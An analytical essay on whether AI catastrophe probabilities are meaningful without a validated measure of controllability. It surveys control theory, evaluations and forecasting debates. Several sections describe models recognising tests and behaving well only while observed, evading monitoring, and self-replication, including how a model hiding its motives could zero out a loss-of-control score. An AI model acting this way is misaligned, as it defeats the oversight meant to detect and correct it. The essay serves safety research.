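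The disagreement over AI looks more like a split between two groups with different theories than like random errors by many people, and Morgan advises against averaging when experts are split in this way. Someone who has to act may still need one number, and formal methods such as belief functions can keep the conflict visible. But the 10% is a fragile compromise between the two theories, and hardly anyone in either group would have given it. Discovering that people could reliably control systems more capable than themselves should move us most of the way towards the sceptics' estimate, while discovering that they couldn't should move us towards the concerned group's estimate or beyond it.

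## What a measure of AI controllability would have to show

To find out whether people can control systems more capable than themselves, researchers need a way to tell how controllable a system is. Premise 2 of the objection is that nobody has a validated technical measure of this. Engineers have had an exact test of controllability for some machines since the 1960s, but it doesn't work on AI, and the reasons help show what a measure for AI would need.

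### An exact test for simple machines

Imagine a trolley on a straight track without friction. Two numbers describe its state: its position and its velocity. Every second it moves by an amount equal to its velocity, and an operator can intervene once. If x(t) is the pair of numbers at second t, and u(t) is the size of the intervention, then

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

The matrix A describes what the trolley does by itself, and B describes what the intervention changes. For this trolley, A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. The top row adds the velocity to the position, and the bottom row leaves the velocity unchanged.

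If the operator can push the trolley, which changes its velocity, then B = (0, 1). A different operator might only be able to lift the trolley and put it down elsewhere on the track, still moving at the same speed. In that case B = (1, 0). The engineer Rudolf Kalman found a simple way to check whether an operator can get such a system from any state to any other. We put B and AB side by side in a matrix and find its rank, which is the number of columns that point in independent directions. With two numbers in the state, the system is controllable if the rank is 2. (With n numbers, the columns run from B and AB up to Aⁿ⁻¹B, and the rank must be n.)

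| | Operator who can push | Operator who can only lift |
|---|---|---|
| B | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| AB | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Matrix [B, AB] | [[0, 1], [1, 1]] | [[1, 1], [0, 0]] |
| Rank | 2 | 1 |
| Controllable? | Yes | No |

The operator who can push can move the trolley from rest at position 0 to rest at position 10 in two seconds. A push of 10 leaves it at position 0 with a velocity of 10, and a push of −10 then brings it to position 10 with a velocity of 0. For the operator who can only lift, both columns represent changes in position only, so a trolley that starts with a velocity of 3 will keep that velocity forever, whatever the operator does.

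A system can be controllable in this sense even if its operator can't keep it in a chosen state or reach that state quickly. The operator who can push can get the trolley to position 10 with a velocity of 3, but can't keep it there, because a second later it will be at 13. The test also assumes that the operator can push as hard as they like. If the hardest possible push is 1, moving the trolley from rest at 0 to rest at 10 takes at least seven seconds instead of two. The trolley still passes Kalman's test, but seven seconds may be too long in an emergency.

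To use the test, the operator has to know the trolley's current state, the matrices A and B, and which state they want. With a large AI model, people lack most of this. Developers can read every number inside the model, but they don't know which of those numbers make up a goal or a plan, if any do. They have no equivalent of A and B for predicting what an instruction will make the model do, so they usually have to run it and see. The target is just as unclear, because people's intentions can't be specified the way a position on a track can. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, points out that even one person's preferences change over time and sometimes contradict each other. An advanced AI system, unlike the trolley, might also be trying to work out what the operator hopes to see.

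### Carrying the idea over to chatbots

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) adapts the formal definition of controllability to AI by treating a conversation as a control process. The user's prompts are the interventions, and a program measures some feature of the model's replies, such as how formal they are. The reachable set contains every result that some sequence of prompts can produce from a given opening. A model is controllable over a range of results if users can reach all of them from every opening or, in a weaker version, from 90% of openings.

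Nobody can calculate the reachable set from equations, so Cheng and colleagues estimate it by sending the model many prompts and recording what comes back. They prove how many samples are enough:

m ≥ max(N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p))

N is the number of kinds of result, δ is the chance of missing one that the researcher will accept, and p is the smallest probability the researcher cares about. Suppose there are two kinds of result, "safe" and "unsafe", and a researcher wants to be 95% sure of seeing either kind if it has at least a 1% chance of appearing. The formula gives 368 samples, or about 3.7 million for results with a one-in-a-million chance. The guarantee covers only the sort of prompts, openings and measurements the researcher chose.

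Models did poorly even on easy tasks. Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models for stories with a particular level of formality, from 0 to 1, and after each attempt told the model the score it had got and the score they wanted. None of the models was fully controllable within five turns without examples to copy, though two were when given five examples. The models often overcorrected after feedback. In one family of models, the largest still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for picking levels at random. When asked for up to 20 objects on a white background, the best image model typically got the number wrong by three or four.

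Larger language models were more controllable in these experiments, which mostly measured whether the models were able to do what the user asked. That offers little reassurance about superintelligence, because the fear is that it will be able to do what people ask but will do something else.

The experiments also measured control by whoever writes the prompt. In this sense, a model is perfectly controllable if any user can get any output from it, but its developer would call such a model dangerous. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), a forerunner of *GenCtrl*, proves that prompts of a limited length can't steer one component of a language model to certain outputs. A developer might welcome this result, though a user might see it as a limit on control.

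### What people mean by losing control

Cheng and colleagues had to decide who was exercising control and what would count as success. Writers on AI risk often skip this step, according to Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), whose paper *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They consider power over other things only part of control, since a farmer who can't cook will go hungry even after a great harvest.

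Most other definitions concern people's control over the AI system itself. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes two official ones. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report requires that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a less demanding definition, under which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour.

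The same system can count as controlled under one of these definitions and not under another. If a model often does unexpected things but its developers can switch it off in a second, they have lost control of it by Uuk and colleagues' standard but not by the International AI Safety Report's. Or an obedient AI system might run a country's food supply so well that everyone forgets how to manage without it. Chin and colleagues could reasonably say that the country has lost some control, because its people can no longer choose to feed themselves another way. A test of obedience would not detect this loss. Researchers call loss of control passive when people stop exercising real oversight, and active when an AI system undermines that oversight.

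Losses of control also differ in how much harm they do and how long they last. Uuk and colleagues describe three degrees: a "deviation" is minor and easy to reverse, a "bounded" loss is severe but reversible, and a "strict" loss is severe and hard to undo. A p(doom) concerns strict losses, but almost all the losses researchers can safely observe are deviations.

### Four tests for a measure

Whichever definition researchers choose, a measure has to meet four requirements before anyone should call it validated. It must be reliable, so that different people who measure the same system get roughly the same result. It must track controllability and not something else, such as general knowledge or the wording of a question. It must predict real incidents, so that systems with worse scores later cause more of them. And it must keep working on systems more capable than those used to develop it.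 A mercury thermometer meets the first three requirements in an ordinary winter, but it can't measure temperatures below about −39°C, where mercury freezes.

Existing measurements in AI safety are often not even reliable. Song and colleagues wrote in 2025 that current methods generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision, and that different tests of an AI system's values can give very different results because of simple details of experimental design. They also found weaknesses in how well tests capture abstract ideas such as deception, and in how well the results carry over to real use. They argue that better measurement would let developers compare systems reliably and work with smaller safety margins.

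Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 recent experiments on eight properties that might lead to a loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and self-replication. Three of the researchers independently graded each experiment on whether it measured the property it was meant to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. No experiment earned a high grade on the last question.

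The six researchers rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which is a grade for the evidence, not a probability. The grade is low mostly because the tests were poor, not because the models behaved well. Three of the six work at the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in developing powerful AI, so they had no obvious motive to mark the evidence down. The researchers also chose experiments partly for their influence, which probably favoured the ones with alarming results.

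This problem may have no solution for the most dangerous properties. The most realistic test of whether a system can copy itself across the internet and survive there is to let it try, which no responsible researcher would do.

### Tests that a model may recognise

Some AI tests measure a capability, such as whether a model can break into a computer. Others measure a propensity, meaning how often the model does something harmful when it has the chance. Controllability depends on both. Overseers can control a model that is unable to escape them, whatever its propensities, and they can also control one that could escape but reliably doesn't.

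A propensity test is only useful if the model behaves the same way in the test as elsewhere. Normally, a researcher who sees no failures in 1,000 tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. But suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, recognises nine tests out of ten, and always behaves well when it recognises one. Researchers will see it misbehave in only 0.5% of their tests. If it recognises every test, they will see no misbehaviour, however many tests of the same kind they run.

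*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped produce, says that reliable testing before release has become harder because more models can distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Developers could therefore release a model without noticing a dangerous capability. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes that the world has few quantitative benchmarks for managing AI risk.

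In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say that one of the most urgent goals for research on loss of control is to develop evaluations that still work on models that can recognise them. They also want researchers to agree on clear "red lines" for the capabilities and propensities that undermine control, which suggests that no accepted scale exists yet. Developers now use AI systems to help with safety evaluations, so somebody has to check those systems too.

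### A score for loss of control

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, try to combine many such tests into one number. Criminologists often explain a crime by a combination of motive, ability and weak supervision. Huang and colleagues apply the same idea to AI, using 29 sets of tests to give each model marks for misaligned motive, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring. They then multiply the three marks:

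loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

They multiply because they think a loss of control requires all three, and a model that completely lacks one should score zero. The 13 leading models they tested scored between 0.06 and 0.17. Quite different models can get the same score. For example, marks of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.12, and so do marks of 0.25, 0.8 and 0.6, but improving motives is more urgent for the first model than for the second.

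A score of 0.12 does not mean a 12% chance of losing control. The product would be a probability only if each mark were the probability of meeting one condition, given that the model had met the others, but the marks are only test results. Huang and colleagues describe the present scores as below a level that might enable a loss of control, but nobody knows what that level is, because finding it would require examples of systems that people had lost control of.

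To check whether the scores predict failures, the team ran each model through 400 cases in contained simulations and counted a failure when the model achieved a harmful objective and a monitoring system didn't catch it. The overall score correlated strongly with the average failure rate across the 13 models, at 0.84. With so few models, a standard calculation gives a plausible range of roughly 0.54 to 0.95, and the models are not fully independent because five of them came from Alibaba's Qwen family. The correlation was lower, at 0.51 to 0.64, when the team compared individual scenarios within each of four types of risk.

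The score seems to measure more than a model's capability. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were rated similarly for capability, but Gemini failed more often. The team also trained one model to correct the bad motives that the tests had revealed, and its failure rate fell from 32% to 25% with almost no loss of general ability. This is better evidence than a correlation because the team intervened on the model's motives. Training the model against all five motives in the framework, including those on which it had done well, reduced failures by the same amount but harmed its general ability more.

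Most of this evidence concerns how well one set of artificial tests predicts another, but we want to know how well the score predicts what models do in real use. Most of the tests behind the score came from established benchmarks, but the team designed the simulations around the same list of behaviours that the score covers. In one of the simulations, the harmful act is part of the model's instructions, so a model that "fails" is arguably being obedient. Predicting real incidents would be a much harder test. People can't wait for a strict loss of control to check a score, but they could see whether models with worse scores later cause more of the smaller malfunctions that already happen.

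Researchers disagree about how to measure some components of controllability. Huang and colleagues include situational awareness, a model's ability to recognise its circumstances, in their evasion score, and the models averaged 0.71 on it. Uuk and colleagues judged that the evidence leaned slightly against models having situational awareness. They had reviewed older models, which may explain part of the difference, but they also found that their conclusion depended heavily on how strictly they graded the experiments. A model may appear situationally aware when it has only memorised facts from its training.

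Worse, the score could fail on the systems that people most need to measure. Suppose a much more capable model has dangerous motives but recognises the tests for them and gives harmless answers. Its mark for motive would be close to zero, and because the formula multiplies the marks, its overall score would be close to zero too, as a harmless model's could be. Huang and colleagues found that most of today's models are much more able to recognise their circumstances than willing to exploit them, so the error may not be serious yet, but it could grow as models improve.

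### Verbal ratings and safety cases

Developers often summarise their evidence in words. Anthropic uses terms such as "low" for the risk from misalignment in its 2026 system cards, which are reports on new models. Such a rating can be a careful judgement, but it isn't a measurement, since one reader may take "low" to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million. The company giving the rating also has a commercial interest in releasing the model. A "low" rating doesn't conflict with Hubinger's estimate of over 10%, because the rating concerns a particular model and his estimate concerns a decade of models that mostly don't exist yet.

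Companies also assess different things, so a "low" rating from one wouldn't mean the same as a "low" from another. According to Chin and colleagues' survey of safety policies, Meta considers its ability to understand and oversee its systems, while xAI measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy. The South Korean company NAVER reviews its models' capabilities after big improvements in performance.

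A safety case is more demanding. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Song and colleagues say that it should cover the system's whole life, all of its safeguards, and how it interacts with the outside world. For a weak system, a developer might simply argue that it lacks the skills to escape human control, which doesn't require measuring its motives. In 2025, they reported broad agreement that AI systems still lacked those skills. As systems become more capable, the argument has to rely more on their propensities and on the safeguards around them, where measurement is weakest.

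Barrett and colleagues borrow a method from safety engineering that could help with such arguments. An analyst lists the losses to prevent, draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and then looks for ways each control could fail. This can reveal dangers that arise even when every part works as its designers intended. The method produces a list of possible failures, not a score. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether it would work for AI that matches or surpasses people.

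A good safety case lets critics see which step they disagree with, unlike an estimate of "low" or 10% given without reasoning. But two reviewers may still reach different conclusions about the same case, and there is no record of how often systems with convincing cases go wrong. A safety case is therefore a good place to use a measure of controllability, if somebody develops one, but it can't replace one.

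### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, and three of his students proposed that AI developers calculate the "Compton constant". News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* defines this as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark told reporters that it isn't enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". The constant is named after Arthur Compton, who said he approved the first atomic test after calculating that the odds of a runaway reaction were slightly less than one in three million.

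PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports Tegmark's own estimate as a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI could pose a threat to humanity, which is a broader event than an AI escaping control. The study behind the proposal concerns how reliably less capable AI systems can oversee more capable ones.

The Compton constant is the quantity people want to know, but defining it doesn't provide a way to measure it. Two companies could make different assumptions about the same superintelligence, calculate 5% and 90%, and have no outcomes from similar systems to show which was right. It isn't really a constant either, since it would depend on how the company built the system and who was overseeing it. Because it is also the probability of a one-off event, anyone who thinks p(doom) is arbitrary without a measure of controllability should have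 the same objection to the Compton constant, and Tegmark's 90% estimate doesn't answer that objection.

Even a correct value would not determine p(doom). If we consider only catastrophes that follow from losing control of a superintelligence, then

P(doom) = P(superintelligence) × P(loss of control | superintelligence) × P(doom | loss of control)

Suppose the Compton constant is 90% and superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by the deadline. Then p(doom) is 22.5% if half of losses of control end in existential catastrophe, and 9% if a fifth do. The proposal is still useful, because a company that has to publish a calculation must also reveal its assumptions, which others can then challenge.

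So premise 2 is true. Formal controllability is exact for the systems it fits, and the new behavioural score has had some success predicting failures in simulations. But none of the candidate measures here has predicted real losses of control, and no one has shown that any of them would work on systems more capable than those already tested. The partial measurements researchers do have could still be informative. We know that one model fails simulated tests more often than another, even though we don't know how dangerous either is.

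### Could control be impossible?

Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of doom at 99% or more, argues that nobody can fully control an autonomous AI system, however good the measurements. In the 2020 paper that Uuk and colleagues summarise, he distinguishes four kinds of control. Explicit control means the system follows orders literally, and implicit control means it applies some common sense. What he calls aligned control means the system works out what the person probably wants. Delegated control means it does what it predicts people would approve of, without waiting for orders.

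No system can always obey explicit orders, because someone could order it to disobey. Literal obedience is also dangerous, since a careless order may lead to a result nobody wanted. Giving the system more freedom to interpret its orders can prevent such accidents, but it makes the system harder to predict, and Yampolskiy holds that people can't reliably control what they can't predict. People have no control once the system makes all the decisions itself, and at every point between that and literal obedience, they give up some control in return for protection from bad orders.

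The paradoxical order "Disobey me" is the weakest part of this argument. It proves that no system can obey every possible order, but no human employee can obey it either, and companies still seem to function. People want control over things that matter, such as whether the system stays switched off.

The claim about prediction is more serious, but people can often limit what something does without predicting its exact behaviour. A good fence will keep a dog in the garden even if its owner doesn't know where it will run next. Uuk and colleagues similarly note that people might control a system with bad goals with sufficient safeguards. Yampolskiy could reply that the fence works because the owner knows roughly how high dogs can jump, and that nobody knows the equivalent limit for a system much cleverer than its owner. This is a good reason to doubt any particular safeguard, but it doesn't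 prove that all of them must fail.

A system can also be safe without being fully controllable. In the example where the operator could only lift the trolley, we can add enough friction to halve its velocity every second. The matrix A becomes [[1, 1], [0, 0.5]], and with B = (1, 0) the rank of [B, AB] is still 1, so the operator still can't control the velocity and the system still fails Kalman's test. But the trolley soon slows almost to a stop by itself, and the operator can then put it wherever they like. Engineers call a system stabilisable if any part that can't be controlled settles down without help.

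Nobody would need to force an AI system to behave well if it reliably wanted what people want. Chin and colleagues go further and argue that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Yampolskiy may be right that full control is impossible, but to justify a 99% probability of catastrophe, he also has to show that whatever remains uncontrolled will almost certainly cause one.

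## Whether a missing measure makes the number arbitrary

Premise 3 of the objection is that a probability is arbitrary if nobody has measured the main thing it depends on. Anyone who accepts this, and who also thinks the risk depends mainly on control, has to reject low estimates like LeCun's as well as high ones like Hubinger's, because neither of them has a way to measure whether people can control advanced AI.

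### Induction, deduction or a guess

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best case for premise 3 in AI as Normal Technology. They say that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. She can use induction, counting similar past cases, as car insurers do. She can use deduction, working out the probability from a theory of how the event comes about. Or she can offer a subjective probability and ask the sceptic to trust her judgement.

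Their example of deduction is a Sherlock Holmes story. Before a stakeout, Holmes announces that he has exactly a two-thirds chance of catching his suspect. The figure sounds absurd out of context, but Holmes knows that the suspect is searching for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon, and he has worked out everything about the man's behaviour except which bust contains it. His theory covers all the possibilities and leaves only one thing unknown, so he doesn't need statistics about jewel thieves.

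AI forecasters have no theory like this. Some have tried to deduce how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming it will need about as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption far shakier than the ones behind asteroid forecasts, and such calculations don't address loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor also think it doesn't help to call an estimate subjective, because a forecaster with neither past cases nor a theory has made the number up. When they read the reasons XPT participants gave for their forecasts, they found speculation that anyone might offer. For example, an AI system might cool the planet to help its computers run faster, accidentally killing everyone, or it might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

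A measure of controllability would supply part of the missing theory. Engineers who know how much weight a bridge can hold can work out which lorries would break it. Forecasters could start from a similar measure for AI if one existed. Without one, they have to rely on their own opinions about how controllable AI is, and if the risk depends mainly on control, those opinions largely determine their estimates.

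This is a serious argument, but it doesn't support premise 3 in its all-or-nothing form. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the usefulness of past cases is a matter of degree, and the same is surely true of theories. A forecaster could therefore have weak support for her estimate rather than none. They also judge the risk themselves, writing that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). One reader asked how they could be confident of this if the evidence is so poor. They could answer that it's easier to tell whether a policy raises a risk than to say how large the risk is. That may be true, but it means we can learn something about the risk from evidence before anyone has measured controllability.

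### Unmeasured is different from unconstrained

An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose the chance of existential catastrophe is 1% if people can control advanced AI and 50% if they can't. Controllability is really a matter of degree, but treating it as a yes-or-no question keeps the arithmetic short. If q is the probability that AI is controllable, the law of total probability gives

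P(doom) = 0.01 × q + 0.5 × (1 − q)

If we know nothing about q, p(doom) could be anywhere from 1% to 50%. Suppose that indirect evidence, such as experience with existing systems, shows that q is between 0.6 and 0.9. The formula then gives a p(doom) between about 6% and 21%, so 1% and 50% are both bad estimates, even though nobody has measured controllability.

We can also add a fallible test. Suppose a controllable system has a 90% chance of passing it and an uncontrollable one has a 30% chance. A pass is three times as likely if the system is controllable, a likelihood ratio of 3. To update q, we turn it into odds and multiply by this ratio. If q is 0.6, the odds are 1.5, and a pass raises them to 4.5, a probability of 0.82. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 10% divided by 70%, or 1/7.

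| What we know | Range for q | Range for p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 1 | 1% to 50% |
| Indirect evidence only | 0.6 to 0.9 | 6% to 21% |
| Indirect evidence, and the system passes | 0.82 to 0.96 | 3% to 10% |
| Indirect evidence, and the system fails | 0.18 to 0.56 | 22% to 41% |
| Indirect evidence, and a pass on a test that controllable and uncontrollable systems pass equally often | 0.6 to 0.9 | 6% to 21% |

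This test would be a poor measure of controllability, since it passes three in ten of the systems it should catch, but a pass still cuts the estimate by about half. In the last row, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the result doesn't change the estimate. That could happen if an uncontrollable system recognised the test and behaved well until it was over.

Premise 3 is therefore false as a general rule, because a quantity can be constrained without being measured. An estimate made before a test should also equal the average of the possible estimates after it, weighted by the chance of each result. Suppose a forecaster thinks q is 0.75, which makes her p(doom) 13.25%. She should give the system a 75% chance of passing. A pass would lower her p(doom) to 5.9% and a failure would raise it to 35.3%, for a weighted average of 13.25%. If her estimate would mean something after the test, it is hard to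 see why it would mean nothing before it.

If the forecaster invented the 0.75, her estimate has no more support than that figure does, and a critic is right to reject it. But the objection is to her reasons, and a forecaster with good reasons for the same figure could answer it. The 1% and the 50% need reasons too. Suppose we know only that the chance of catastrophe is between 0.1% and 5% with control, and between 20% and 90% without it. With q still between 0.6 and 0.9, p(doom) could be anything from 2% to 39%. On those assumptions we could reject both LeCun's near-zero estimate and Yampolskiy's 99%, but not much in between.

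Even good measurements can leave a probability almost unconstrained. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, in which the number of deaths followed a clear statistical pattern. Extrapolating the pattern gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause human extinction in the next fifty years. But the death tolls in the data span three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation covers another seven. A slight downward bend in the curve would make the estimate at least a thousand times smaller. titotal advises against taking the result seriously, even though researchers have measured deaths from terrorism far better than the controllability of AI.

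### Why ignorance doesn't supply a number

A forecaster without evidence about q might apply the principle of indifference and treat every possibility as equally likely. But even if everyone agrees on what counts as control and catastrophe, her answer depends on how she describes the possibilities, as it did with the factory's cubes of unknown size. The table uses the same 1% and 50% as before.

| What the forecaster treats as equally likely | Average q | P(doom) |
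|---|---|---|
| Every value of q from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 25.5% |
| Every value, from 0 to 1, of the chance of keeping control in each of ten crises | 0.09 | 45.5% |
| Every order of magnitude, from 1 in 10,000 to 1, for the chance of losing control | 0.89 | 6.3% |

In the second row, people stay in control only if they get through all ten crises, so q is the chance of surviving one crisis raised to the tenth power. All three forecasters could honestly say that they have no idea whether people can control AI. Their estimates differ by a factor of seven because they describe their ignorance in different ways. If p(doom) came only from the principle of indifference, critics would be right to call it arbitrary.

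A modest-sounding number can also be badly wrong. In an example from titotal, Ed is asked how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a huge eruption in the next fifty years. He knows very little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't erupt, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes Ed's number about 700 times too high. Knowing little about an event is no reason to give it at least a 5% chance. But Ed's mistake doesn't show that low estimates are safer for AI, because we need geological evidence to know that his estimate was too high.

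### Partial identification

When the evidence doesn't settle a quantity, we can work out which values it rules out and leave the rest open. Economists call this partial identification. The economist Charles Manski has spent much of his career on it, and Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, applies the law of total probability to surveys that some people don't answer:

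P(yes) = P(yes | answered) × P(answered) + P(yes | didn't answer) × P(didn't answer)

The survey provides every term except the chance that someone who didn't answer would have said yes. That chance could be anything from 0 to 1, which gives a range for the overall share who would say yes. The same calculation gives a range of 6% to 91% for the share of worried researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

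*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) describes a die that works the same way. You have seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star must be at least 1/6, since there is one star, and at most 4/6, since there are two blanks. If you assume that the hidden faces are like the ones you have seen, you get 1/3. If you assume that each hidden face is equally likely to have a star or not, you get 5/12. Both figures depend on assumptions about the hidden faces, but an estimate of 90% is wrong under any assumption because it exceeds the maximum of 4/6.

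Manski complains that researchers used to think the evidence either determined a quantity or didn't, so they added assumptions until they got a single answer. Under what he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. The AI example involves the same choice. Someone who assumes that AI systems will always be obedient tools can confidently put p(doom) at 1%, and someone who assumes that nobody can control a superintelligence can put it at 50% just as confidently. A person who assumes neither has to accept a range, but people on both sides can agree on that range. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) notes that data and credible assumptions may tell us a lot about a quantity without revealing it exactly.

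*Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) describes another way researchers avoid uncertainty, by switching to a question that has a precise answer. Manski compares them to a drunk who loses his key on one side of the street but looks for it on the other because the lamppost is there. AI forecasters could make the same mistake by predicting benchmark scores and treating those forecasts as predictions about control.

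### Two frameworks, one history

Critics of p(doom) can accept all of this and make the stronger claim that the evidence about AI leaves the range extremely wide and will keep doing so until it is too late. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 forum essay that has not been peer reviewed, makes the most detailed argument for this. It accepts that people can have credences about unique events and update them on evidence. It calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific frameworks agree on it once they take account of the evidence. The chance that an asteroid will cause extinction is canonical, because everyone uses the same physics and telescopes keep providing relevant data.

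The essay uses two frameworks for AI risk only as examples of different starting points, not as full accounts of what their proponents believe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, replied with a parable in which superintelligence is more like an incoming asteroid. Bostrom doesn't commit to a probability of catastrophe in his paper, and considers values from 1% to 99%.

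Both frameworks have to fit everything that has happened so far. We would expect another year without catastrophe if AI is safe, but also if AI is going to kill everyone later. If the two frameworks make every observation equally likely, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and people keep whatever odds they started with. The author calls this evidential screening and connects it to Manski's work, since the data leave a wide range and people use their frameworks to pick a point inside it.

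Those starting odds depend on which explanations seem simple. The essay borrows a rule from information theory that halves the initial probability of an explanation for every extra bit needed to describe it. A person who already thinks in terms of misaligned goals can describe catastrophe briefly, while someone who thinks in terms of institutions and treatments may find safety easier to describe. Suppose each can describe their favoured outcome in five fewer bits. One starts with odds of 32 to 1 for the dangerous theories, and the other with 32 to 1 against. If the dangerous theories imply a 50% chance of catastrophe and the safe ones imply 1%, their estimates are 48.5% and 2.5%. The difference can't exceed a limit set by how hard it is to translate one framework into the other, so the essay doesn't say that every number is acceptable. But within that limit, more data won't bring the estimates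 closer if both sets of theories predict the data equally well, because the likelihood ratio then stays at 1.

The essay's result depends on the assumption that all the evidence together has a tiny effect. If the two people see five independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if the safe theories are true, their estimates fall to 6.7% and 1%. It isn't enough for each piece to be weak, because even very weak evidence can add up. After a hundred independent observations with a likelihood ratio of just 1.05, the estimates would be about 11% and 1%. The essay includes the assumption in its definition of evidential screening and proves what follows, but it doesn't prove that the evidence about AI fits the definition.

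It also claims that a thousand years of safe AI wouldn't change anyone's mind. That might be true of someone who never says when to expect catastrophe, but most people with a high p(doom) do. If one theory gives catastrophe a 0.5% chance each year and another gives it a 0.001% chance, a thousand years of superintelligent AI without disaster would be about 150 times as likely under the second theory.

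Another argument in the essay is that people with different frameworks can update in opposite directions on the same evidence. Suppose a new AI model finds many previously unknown security flaws. One person takes this as a sign that AI is getting more capable faster than people are learning to control it, and raises their estimate of the risk. Another expects the shock to make governments act in time, and lowers theirs. If observations like this are common, two people could drift apart as often as they come together. In a simple version of the essay's model, they start ten bits apart and each observation moves them one bit closer together or further apart. They would need an average of 50 observations to agree if 40% of observations pushed them apart, and 500 if 49% did. If more than half did, they might never agree.

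This is a plausible account of why arguments about AI last so long. However, it doesn't show that the evidence is useless, because the discovery of the flaws changed both people's estimates. They disagree about what happens next, and they can find out. If governments do nothing after several such shocks, the more relaxed person has lost their reason for being relaxed.

The essay also argues that nobody can define the event properly. Some definitions of existential catastrophe refer to a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and no simulation of a finite period can show that a loss is permanent, since people might recover a year after it ends. That is a fair objection to the word "permanent", but forecasters can use a different definition. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* includes extinction and also unrecoverable collapse, which it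 defines as the world's population staying below a million, or the world economy staying below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A million years is an odd threshold, but it makes the question definite, and asking whether everyone will be dead by 2100 is simpler still.

### The meteor that nobody has seen before

One reader of the essay objected by imagining intelligent aliens on a planet that has never had a meteor strike, who see a meteor the size of the Moon heading straight for them. The aliens have no past strikes to count, but they know enough physics and geology to say that they will probably die. The reader thought AI was similar, because we already know a great deal about algorithms, economics and politics, and people who argue about AI risk constantly use that knowledge to test each other's theories. In the reader's view, an ideal reasoner with enough patience should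 be able to settle the argument from what we know today.

The author agreed about the meteor because, although the strike would be unprecedented, the aliens could learn how gravity and collisions work by studying other objects. With AI, people disagree about the mechanism. The author also denied that unlimited reasoning would help, because even a perfect reasoner has only the existing evidence to work from. If two theories explain everything we have seen equally well, thinking harder about those observations won't show which is right.

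This reply is right about reasoning, but it concedes an important point. If the aliens can estimate their risk, a probability isn't arbitrary just because the event is unprecedented. The question is then whether people can investigate the mechanism, which seems at least partly possible. Researchers can check whether training gives today's models unintended goals and whether those models resist correction. The results may not hold for superintelligence, whereas gravity works the same way on large and small rocks, so this evidence is weaker than the aliens' but still relevant.

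The essay's own solution is to look for precursors, which are observable events that both sides agree would come before a catastrophe. One example is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources without human help. The two sides would also have to agree beforehand on whether seeing the event should raise or lower the estimate. Both would then learn something whether or not it happened.

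### Does recent evidence favour either side?

In 2023, the adversarial collaboration found at least one such precursor, which was whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a yes would worry the sceptics more, because they distrusted theoretical arguments but would take a real demonstration seriously. The concerned group would worry less if the answer was no, because models would have improved for years without showing these abilities. The two sides therefore agreed on what the evidence would mean, though the answer would resolve only a small part of their disagreement.

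Some individuals expected other questions to change their minds more. In one of the institute's examples, a sceptic would go from 1% to 3.37% if a particular event happened, a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. In another, a concerned participant would go from 25% to 6.2% after a different event, a likelihood ratio of about 1/5. Both ratios are far from 1, but the sceptics and the concerned group mostly cared about different questions, so the evidence that would change one side's mind often wouldn't change the other's.

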